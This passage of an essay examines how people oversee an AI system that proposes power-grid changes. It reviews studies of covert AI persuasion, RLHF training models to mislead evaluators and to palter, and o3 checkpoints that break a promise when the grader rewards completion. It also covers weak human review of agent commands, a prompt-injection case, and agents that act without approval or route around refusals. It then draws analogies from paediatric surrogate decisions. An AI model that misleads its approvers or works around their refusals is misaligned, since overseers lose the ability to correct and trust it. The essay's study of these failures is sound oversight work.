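In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the best evidence against alarm. They built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. That version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage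 points, respectively.

The stealth version persuaded people less partly because 40% of those assigned to it never saw the topic raised. That wouldn't protect the grid operators, because every approval request is about the system's own proposal. But even people who did see the stealth arguments changed their views far less than those who had the open conversation, perhaps because the arguments were brief. A one-line summary is even shorter, so on this evidence a short fixed notice is probably much less persuasive than a system that operators can question at length. However, the system they can question is also the one that might help them understand the proposal.

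People can learn to resist an unreliable persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Those working alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. But people followed its wrong advice less often as the quiz went on, and they became more sceptical after confidently rejecting one of its arguments.

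This supports Kumar's view that one round is not enough. However, the quiz takers sometimes knew the answer, so they could tell that the advice was wrong. Operators who can't follow a plan will learn from experience only if somebody examines the results and tells them which approvals were mistakes.

### Training that rewards approval

A system can become persuasive without being instructed to persuade. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to score well. This reinforces anything that raises ratings, whether or not it improves the answers, and is one way the inadvertent manipulation Kumar describes could arise.

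In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write.

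In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the set-up. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and the model that supplied the scores never saw the passage. When they fixed this in one version of the task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the study. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original figures show how often ordinary training does so.

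Their criticism weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary training, but it makes the experiment more like the grid case. A judge who cannot see the passage can only reward answers that sound right, and an operator who cannot follow 40,000 changes is in much the same position. If a company trained its system on such operators' approvals, the fault that Chandna and colleagues found would be permanent.

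Later work does not depend on that set-up. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test about recommending products, it also increased unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A system that picks the most flattering of ten truthful summaries is paltering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar problem in a product that people were using, where an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it validated a user who claimed to be God.

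More recent research tests whether training makes models act on what they believe the judge rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents stating that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained other copies on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task that tempted it to break the promise.

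A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in choices of coding style, although it was weaker on some tasks.

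The grader in this experiment was a program, so the result does not show that models already treat human approvers the same way. But a company that feeds its operators' clicks back into training makes those operators graders. The system would then have a growing record of what each operator accepts, and training would reinforce whatever led them to approve. The utility can forbid that use of its logs, but it would still need to ask how the developer originally trained the system, because a model trained on other people's approval may have learned ways to win approval that also work on operators.

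## What people notice when they approve AI agents' actions

An approver who doesn't read a request can approve it without being persuaded. The best evidence on how carefully people read requests comes from studies of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf. Approvers could have understood most of the actions in these studies with a little effort, so their mistakes have other causes.

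### How an agent asks for permission

To delete a file, a language model must write a request to use a tool. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A long task can take hundreds of these steps, and the program can pause before any of them to ask the user's permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that ask for permission this way, which makes these requests one of the two most common kinds of control in the industry.

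AI agents differ in when they stop for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It also has a plan mode, in which the agent researches the task and presents a written plan. The user can approve the plan and leave the individual steps to an automated check, approve it but review each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning.

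OpenAI's agent Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks before going outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions crossed that boundary and would have interrupted a user approving them by hand. OpenAI says users can allow an action once or allow that type of action for the whole session.

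Approval prompts can also give users less control than they appear to. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents, which tended either to interrupt users often or to leave decisions to an automated reviewer that users could barely see or adjust. In one test, Anthropic's Claude chatbot created a draft email without asking, even though the researchers had set it to require approval. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request.

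### One dangerous command among routine ones

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The figure leaves out everyone who has turned the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

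The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be right, but a plan is a proposal about what to build, so a user may reject one because they want a different design or one more feature, rather than because they spotted a danger.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out what people notice. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the vendor was watching how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including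 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Earlier prompts don't make a command harder to understand, so the decline suggests that their attention was fading. But tiredness can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. Many had probably already formed the habit of clicking yes. They also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, and a developer whose own files were at risk might look harder. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the study.

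People do better when they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock, making about 409,000 decisions. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew their job was to find them. The average player still missed one in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The two miss rates aren't directly comparable, because this was a game and its commands differed from Anthropic's. Still, real work is more like the testers' situation, where the danger was rare and nobody had warned them about it.

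### How much an approval tells us

Suppose that 1% of the commands an agent proposes are dangerous. Of 10,000 commands, 100 are then dangerous and 9,900 are harmless. If people approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, about 86 go ahead. If they approve 97% of the others, 9,603 of those go ahead too. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089, or 0.89%.

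Before review, the chance that the command was dangerous was 1%. Approval lowered that chance by about a ninth. A reviewer who caught 89% of dangerous commands, and approved harmless ones as often as the actual reviewers did, would have lowered it to 0.11%.

A refusal is more informative than an approval. On the same assumptions, a refused command has a 4.4% chance of being dangerous, more than four times the starting rate, although nearly all refused commands are still harmless. Late in their sessions, the testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, review adds almost nothing, because an approved command has a 0.98% chance of being dangerous and a refused one has a 1.7% chance.

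The two approval rates come from different settings, since the 97% is for ordinary users answering every kind of prompt and the 86.4% is for paid testers answering one planted prompt each. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and the estimate of how much an approval changes the odds of danger depends on that rate. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, their approvals would carry no information about whether a command was dangerous. The assumption that 1% of commands are dangerous matters much less, because an approval multiplies the odds of danger by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, whatever the starting rate.

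### What the screen leaves out

Some approvals go wrong even though the person reads every word. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, for example by deleting them or leaking passwords. The user's part in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. (The two groups can overlap.)

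The uninformative prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex asked for permission to run a dense script of several chained commands. The prompt could have stated the effect plainly in one line. People rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so we can't use these reports to estimate how often prompts fail. But where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered from the harm, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

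*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better approval screen helps. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed that tool and recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see that the request breaks the user's rule.

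Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect just above the buttons. For report.csv, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the volunteers had to decide whether that broke the rule.

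| Screen (Hossain and colleagues) | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

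Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last, while legitimate approvals fell by only 6, so the later screens mostly helped volunteers tell the two apart. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from organization alone is uncertain. After adjustment, people using the fourth screen approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those using the third, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each screen, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

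If 1% of requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in this study, a request approved on the first screen would have a 0.60% chance of being unsafe, and one approved on the fourth would have a 0.28% chance. Those figures are probably optimistic, because Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main problem when violations are rare. The fourth screen also takes twice as long as the first. Someone who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them, and I doubt many people would keep that up for a month.

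The fourth screen also had a weakness when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People then approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the full log or the organized version. They also had to trust whoever wrote the statement of consequences. The statements in the experiment were correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring program that would have to supply the evidence in practice, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A summary that sounds certain but leaves out the violation might be worse than no summary. Their program at least works from a record of what the agent did instead of the agent's own account, while the grid operators' one-line summary has no such independent source.

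People may still approve actions they didn't ask for when those actions are described in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action saw each one described in ordinary words. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task and took about eight seconds per decision.

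Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post saying that the user was travelling only 21% of the time. They seem to have weighed the consequences, and someone may be glad of a phone call they didn't ask for. More worryingly, people couldn't tell how well they were protected. Yan also tested a group who wrote permission rules in advance, and they let more of the extras through but reported a similar sense of control.

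### What an agent does after a refusal

Programmers who use agents every day describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

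About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it only works if people can tell from the prompt that an action is risky, and they can't tell that from "python3 setup.py". Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may be tired or in a hurry. An agent would be wrong to conclude from a week of hasty approvals that it can stop asking.

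One interviewee, P12, was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working. P12 felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent may instead have found another way that respected the refusals, but P12 couldn't tell which had happened.

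Companies often want agents to look for another way when an action is refused. Trębacz and colleagues report that when OpenAI's automated reviewer denies an action, Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. But an alternative can also defeat the purpose of the refusal. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that were blocked from opening a particular file with their built-in file-reading tool and read it with an ordinary shell command instead. If I refuse to let an agent read my password file, I may mean that it should find the information elsewhere, or that it should do nothing that needs my passwords. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people say which they mean.

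On the grid, a system could follow a rule that a refusal stops the plan without respecting the refusal. Suppose an operator rejects the plan because it would weaken the overload protection. The system could drop that plan and reach much the same result through a few hundred small adjustments that don't need approval, even though the operator's objection applies to those too. The company should therefore record the reason for a refusal and apply it to whatever the system proposes next, including the small adjustments.

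### Attention and understanding

To catch a dangerous action, a person has to look at the request and recognize what is wrong with it. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so its study mostly measured whether people looked. The four screens and the file reports show what happens when the evidence of danger is missing or scattered. No one in these studies was asked to approve an action that would have stayed incomprehensible after a good explanation. The 13.6% therefore doesn't estimate how often operators would catch a bad grid plan. Operators may look more often than that, because people who see one major plan a month could well give it more attention than a programmer gives one of dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

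Paying more attention would do little to help operators, though. If nothing on the screen distinguishes a bad plan from a good one, operators who study it for an hour will refuse both equally often, so if 1% of all plans are bad, 1% of the approved plans will be bad too. Extra information helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers because they could compare it with an instruction they understood, such as "summary totals only". Operators can't make that comparison with a log of 40,000 changes. They could make it with an independently checked forecast of which towns would lose power, but they would still have to read the forecast, which the testers failed to do.

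These results also affect who is responsible when someone approves an action carelessly. Dougherty's view that people who tick the box are responsible for their own ignorance seems fair for one clear prompt. It is much less fair for the two-hundredth prompt of the day, especially if the company that wrote it knows from its own tests that most people would approve a dangerous command. Such a company can't treat the click as a considered decision. Anthropic responded by having an automated check make most of these decisions, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is reasonable only if these reviews are rare and clear enough for people to do properly.

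A utility could copy Anthropic's method to test whether its operators meet that condition. It could occasionally show them a plan whose summary plainly states that a hospital would lose power with no backup, and make sure that approving it has no effect. If they approve it, the utility should stop relying on their approval of real plans. If they refuse it, the utility knows that they read the screen, but not whether they would catch a danger missing from the screen.

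## Who judges for a person who cannot

If a danger does not show on the operators' screen, somebody else has to look for it. Courts and hospitals have several standards for making decisions for people who cannot decide for themselves, such as small children and adults with advanced dementia. These standards often lead to the same decision, but they support different ones in the case of Oshin Kiszko, a boy in Western Australia with a brain tumour.

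### Three rulings about one boy

Oshin was five when doctors in Perth found a tumour, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Parents finally "win" palliative care for child in Western Australia* (2016). After surgery, the doctors recommended chemotherapy and radiation to his brain and spine, which they thought gave him a 50–60% chance of a cure. His parents refused both because they preferred alternative treatment and feared the discomfort of chemotherapy and the lasting effects of radiation.

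The hospital went to court, and in March 2016 Justice Thackray ordered chemotherapy. HBA Legal's *Director Clinical Services, Child and Adolescent Health Services and Kiszko & Anor* (2016) reports that he was sure Oshin would otherwise die within months, and that he gave most weight to the prospect of a long-term cure. The cancer receded, but not enough for chemotherapy to work on its own.

In May the court refused the hospital's request to give Oshin radiotherapy. *Court Weighs up Quality vs Length of Child's Life* (Bird, 2016) quotes the judge as seeing two moral questions in the case: whether to put more emphasis on life itself or on its quality, and whether a judge or Oshin's parents should decide that. Later that year his parents decided to stop trying for a cure. By then delays had reduced his chances, and Justice O'Brien ruled that palliative care was in his best interests.

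### What the patient would have wanted

Deciding for someone is simplest when they left instructions while they were competent. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, points out that the instructions must also be specific enough to apply to the decision. However, the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended setting an advance directive aside if surrogates and clinicians judge that following it is not in the patient's best interest, according to *The Best Interests Standard for Incompetent or Incapacitated Persons of All Ages* (2007). The recommendation was controversial within the Council.

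When a patient has left no instructions, a surrogate can use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. For an adult, the surrogate can draw on decades of remarks, habits and religious practice, though critics say relatives easily read their own values into that evidence. Oshin had left no such evidence, because a six-year-old has no settled view on how much mental ability he would give up for a better chance of growing up. Diekema thinks neither standard suits young children, and Salter (2026), in *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, likewise says clinicians don't strictly apply substituted judgment to patients who have probably never been competent.

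The grid operators are better placed than Oshin because they can leave instructions now. They can only forbid what they can foresee, but they could rule out any plan that disables the overload protection or cuts off a hospital without backup power. Those limits would apply even to plans they cannot understand.

### Best interests as a maximum or a reasonable choice

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock define the best-interests standard as "acting so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". In March this standard clearly favoured treating Oshin, since the alternative was death within months. By May it was much harder to apply. An independent paediatric oncologist considered both chemotherapy alone and chemotherapy with radiation acceptable, and noted that radiation can impair a young child's thinking. Buchanan and Brock's definition gives no way to weigh years of life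 against mental ability.

Loretta Kopelman, another philosopher, reads the standard less strictly. She thinks it requires adults to focus on the child and choose wisely among the alternatives, "taking into account how our lives are woven together". They need not choose what is literally best for the child. On this reading, Oshin's parents could reasonably have chosen either of the oncologist's options in May, but their refusal of all treatment in March is hard to call reasonable.

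Diekema objects that Kopelman describes a different standard but still calls it the best-interests standard. He may be right about the name, but his own example shows why parents need a standard looser than always doing what is best for the child. When he takes his children along on a drive to get coffee, he exposes them to a small risk without benefiting them, and few people would say he must stay at home.

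### When others may overrule the parents

Salter separates how parents should decide for their child from when the state may overrule them. Parents can aim for what is best for the child, while the state steps in only to prevent something much worse. Much of the argument about best interests is about when the state may overrule parents.

Under Diekema's harm threshold, the state should intervene only if parents' refusal of treatment puts the child at significant risk of serious, preventable harm. The harm must also be imminent. The treatment must be necessary, proven and clearly better for the child than what the parents prefer, and there must be nothing less intrusive available. Officials must treat similar cases alike, and most parents should be able to agree that intervening was reasonable.

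Ordering chemotherapy in March probably met these conditions, but ordering radiotherapy in May probably did not, because Diekema requires expert consensus and the experts disagreed. He also discusses Colin Newmark, an American boy with lymphoma whose parents were Christian Scientists. Delaware's Supreme Court let them refuse chemotherapy because it was dangerous and gave Colin less than a 40% chance of survival. Oshin's case came to resemble Colin's more closely as Oshin's chance of survival fell.

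Lainie Friedman Ross would give parents more discretion under her principle of constrained parental autonomy. Parents may trade one child's interests against the family's as long as they secure each child's basic needs, including the abilities needed to run their own life as an adult. Quist (2019), in *Pediatric Decision Making*, sides with Ross and quotes her view that outsiders should not consider intervening "if parents make good enough decisions". Treating Oshin and not treating him both threatened a basic need, because he would die without treatment and radiation might damage his ability to think. Ross would also allow intervention only when treatment is highly likely to succeed, and people could disagree about whether 50–60% is high.

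The standards also differ over how much the rest of the family counts. Under Ross's model, the parents' exhaustion or a sibling's needs can matter in their own right, while under Buchanan and Brock's they matter only if they affect Oshin.

Lynn Gillam and two colleagues in Melbourne turned the harm threshold into a tool for hospitals, the zone of parental discretion. The University of Melbourne lists the five questions it has doctors ask: what the parents want, how that would affect the child, whether it would probably cause significant harm, how overriding the parents would affect the child, and whether overriding them would be worse. In The Conversation's *When parents disagree with doctors on a child's treatment*, the tool's developers explain that parents may choose a second-best operation that is still very likely to work, but not refuse physiotherapy their child needs to walk again.

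The last two questions matter greatly in Oshin's case. HWL Ebsworth reports that his mother, in protest, refused to comfort him during a court-ordered procedure and filmed his reaction instead. Justice O'Brien gave significant weight to how the dispute had affected the parents' ability to care for their son, but declined to consider their admitted part in the delay that had reduced his chances. *Parents' Opposition to Potentially Life-saving Treatment for Minors* (2016) criticizes the rulings for setting a precedent that could let parents engineer the outcome they want.

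The judge probably had little choice by then, because Oshin's distress was real whoever had caused it. It is better to act before the harm builds up, and the same article recommends that child protection authorities start proceedings promptly when negotiation fails. A company could create a similar problem on the grid by making some of the changes before it asks for approval, then correctly pointing out that a refusal would now be dangerous. The utility should therefore forbid any change before approval.

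Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, defend the best interests standard against the harm threshold. They argue that harm is just as vague as best interests, and that the threshold favours parents only because its supporters already presume that parents should choose. If the presumption lay with doctors instead, then under the same threshold doctors would decide between two treatments when neither would do significant harm.

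A company might claim that its AI system may decide for people as long as it does them no significant harm. Parents get that leeway because they usually love their child, know him well and have to live with the result. Archard and colleagues doubt that these reasons are as strong as people assume, since a parent can know what a child likes without knowing which treatment is good for him. A company that sells grid software has a much weaker claim than a parent, so avoiding significant harm would not give its system the right to decide.

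### Will and preferences

The committee that oversees the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best-interests standard for adults. In a 2014 interpretation of the convention, it told governments to replace guardianship with support that helps people make their own decisions. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of that person's will and preferences. *Legal Capacity for All* (2024) argues for giving older people this kind of help with decisions. American courts can otherwise appoint a surrogate for them.

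The committee's approach resembles substituted judgment, in which a surrogate imagines what the patient would choose if she were competent. But someone interpreting her will and preferences must also take seriously what she says and does now. When Mrs P, the woman with dementia, dislodged her feeding tube, she was arguably expressing her will, and the interpreter could not dismiss it as a symptom.

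The committee kept the best-interests standard for children, but a child's present wishes can still guide a decision. Salter describes a hypothetical nine-year-old, Jaylen, who has Crohn's disease and whose parents prefer an unproven diet to the drug his doctor recommends. Jaylen can't compare the long-term risks, but he can say that his stomach problems make it hard to play soccer with his friends. The adults can learn from this what he most wants from a treatment.

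Critics raise several objections to replacing the best-interests standard. A person's will and preferences can conflict, as when someone in a manic episode wants to give away money she has spent years saving for her children. If a person has never been able to communicate much, the interpreter may have almost no evidence of what the person wants and will fall back on best interests without admitting it. The approach may also leave people unprotected when they want something that will badly hurt them. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood the convention to allow substitute decisions as a last resort.

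These objections have less force for the operators, who can say what they want. They need help applying their priorities to a plan they cannot read, which is closer to support than to guardianship. But whoever helps them could distort those priorities, so the choice of helper matters.

### What a guardian adds

A parent usually knows less medicine than the doctor but can understand what a treatment would do to the child, ask awkward questions and get a second opinion. The parent also owes loyalty to this child, while the doctor has other patients and an employer to consider. Because the parent and the doctor are different people, the parent may notice the doctor's mistakes.

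Parents can judge badly for their child. Archard and colleagues quote an English judge on how "the flattering voice of hope" can amplify parents' love and affect their decisions. In Oshin's case, the court therefore relied on more people than his parents. He had his own lawyer, an independent oncologist wrote a report, and a judge heard both the hospital and the parents.

The grid system, by contrast, does almost all of this work itself. It proposes the 40,000 changes, writes the summary, and answers if an operator asks whether the plan is good for the two towns that would lose power first. Suppose it has wrongly assumed that people care more about cost than about which towns lose power. That assumption will shape the plan, the summary and the answer. Even if the system is completely honest, it could mislead everyone, because the operator will have nothing else to check them against.

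*AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) describes a safer division of work. In its hypothetical case, eleven-year-old Emily may need spinal surgery that would interfere with her gymnastics, and her parents disagree about it. A language model answers her questions and explains the operation to each parent. But her surgeons propose the treatment, her parents make the decision with her, and clinicians review the conversations and remain responsible for valid consent. When families and doctors disagree, Allen and colleagues want the software to record the disagreement and alert people who can resolve it. They also warn that software can keep urging a patient to reconsider indefinitely, whereas a clinic appointment ends. A system that both proposed a treatment and acted as the patient's guardian could do this and present the pressure as concern for the patient's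 welfare.

### Who could be the guardian

Independent power engineers are an obvious choice to judge the plan for the operators. They would not have to follow how all the changes work together, but they would have to understand what the plan would do and be able to test its predictions. If they can't test them, they can't judge the plan any better than the operators can. They may also favor whoever pays them, since the company wants to sell its system and the utility wants to save money.

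Expertise doesn't settle questions of value either. The oncologist in Oshin's case could say that two treatments were acceptable, but had no special authority on how much mental ability was worth giving up for a better chance of survival. Engineers can predict how often each town would lose power, but its residents should have a say in whether that is fair.

Unlike an adviser, a regulator or court can make the company hand over test results and can stop the plan. It would need to understand whose interests conflict and what evidence is missing, and it could hire engineering experts. Its duty is to the public rather than to a single patient, so a regulator acting for the whole region might accept outages that the two towns would fight. The towns may therefore need their own advocate, as Oshin did. Regulators and courts are also slow, so if plans arrived every week, the regulator would have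 to set general limits in advance and examine only the plans that fell outside them.

A second AI system may be the only judge that can follow all 40,000 changes. It would also have to know what the people who depend on the grid care about, and it would be no easier for them to confirm that it serves them than to confirm that the first system does. Allen and colleagues caution against treating language models as neutral mediators, because many AI systems have built-in values and biases. Anthropic's automated check caught far more planted commands than people did, but people could have recognized those commands as dangerous if they had looked.

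Two systems can also share blind spots. Suppose each misses 10% of bad plans. Only 1% of bad plans get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 10% do if they make exactly the same mistakes, and then the second system adds nothing. The utility should therefore get the second system from a different developer and make sure nobody trains it to win approval for plans. The second system would be most useful for finding specific faults. If it reports that one step would cut power to a dialysis clinic, engineers can check that step without understanding the rest of the plan.

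None of these candidates does everything a good parent does. The most workable arrangement is probably a regulator with the guardian's authority, advised by engineers and a second AI system. If together they still can't test a plan, the plan has no guardian, however many people approve it.

### What an AI system could be aligned to

Developers also face the choice between these standards when they decide what an AI system should aim for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind lists six things an AI system could follow. Most have a rough counterpart in deciding for patients.

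| What the system follows (Gabriel) | Closest counterpart in medicine | What this could mean on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Advance instructions, read literally | Told to prevent overloads, the system cuts off half the region |
| Expressed intentions | Advance instructions, read for their purpose | It prevents overloads while keeping the power on, as the operators meant |
| Revealed preferences | Inference from past behaviour | It favours cheap plans because operators have usually approved those |
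| Informed preferences | Substituted judgment | It chooses what the operators would want if they were rational and understood everything |
| Interests or well-being | Best interests | It chooses what is best for people, even if they would choose something else |
| Values | No close counterpart | It does what is morally right as an individual or society defines it, perhaps by sharing outages fairly |

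The choice of target affects how much an actual refusal counts. If the system follows instructions, an operator's refusal stops the plan. If it follows informed preferences, the refusal is only evidence of what the operator would say with more knowledge, and the system may conclude that a better-informed operator would have agreed. If it follows well-being, even a fully informed refusal can be overridden. In the last two cases, overriding the refusal is the mistake Groll warned about if the decision was the operator's to make, even when the system is right about the operator's interests.

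Best interests appear explicitly in the fifth row, but developers can use a weaker version. They could build a system that follows instructions unless doing so risks serious harm, in which case it stops and asks. This resembles Diekema's threshold, except that the system could only hold back and could not impose a plan it thinks is better for people.

Gabriel looks for principles that people could endorse as fair despite their moral disagreements. This standard suits the grid better than any one person's well-being, because no plan is best for everyone who uses electricity. Under it, the operators' preferences, however well informed, cannot determine what is fair to the two towns.

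### Consulting a model of the person

Some people suggest that an AI system could respect a less powerful person by building the most accurate model of her it can, correcting the model whenever she does something unexpected, and then negotiating with the model as an equal. If this worked, an operator would in effect have a representative who shared her priorities and could keep up with the system.

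The suggestion has a serious difficulty. If the model has only the operator's knowledge, it can't assess the 40,000 changes any better than she can. If it has enough knowledge to assess them, its preferences may no longer match hers, much as Conitzer's ants would become different creatures if they could understand what humans do. Correcting the model against her behaviour won't reveal the error, because nothing she does shows what she would think if she understood the plan.

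The difficulty is less severe when only a little knowledge is added. A model could predict how an operator would react after an hour's briefing on which towns would lose power, and the utility could check the prediction by briefing some operators. There is more reason to trust a prediction when it depends less on knowledge that no person could acquire.

Even a perfect prediction of someone's answer would not be permission. If I am certain that you would lend me your mug, I should still ask you when you are sitting across the table. Predicting someone's answer is most defensible when she can't give it herself, as when a surrogate decides for an unconscious patient. The operators can answer, since they are awake and in the control room.

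The company that proposes a plan could also misuse the model. If the model can predict which plans an operator would reject, it can also predict which of ten truthful summaries would get her to approve one. The company should therefore not have access to it. An independent guardian could use it to look for objections that the operators might raise if they knew more, and discuss those objections with them. The guardian should investigate any predicted refusal before anyone asks for approval. Even when the model predicts approval, someone should still ask the operators. If they refuse, their refusal should stand and the guardian should correct the model.

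## Objections to paternalism and to lasting dependence on AI

Even if a guardian predicts what is good for people better than they can, they will sometimes refuse it. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone may override such a refusal for the person's own good. People usually defend overriding children's refusals on the grounds that children grow up, but people may never catch up with AI systems.

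The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defines paternalism as roughly interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. His later entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes this will do the other good. These conditions can be met even if the other person doesn't object or notice.

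Overruling the grid operators to prevent a blackout in two towns would protect other people, so it would not usually be paternalism. Dworkin describes an "impure" kind of paternalism, in which the state restricts one group to protect another, for example by banning cigarette manufacturing. The blackout case is different because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, but the towns' residents can't choose to avoid a blackout. The objections to paternalism apply most clearly when the person being overruled is deciding only for herself.

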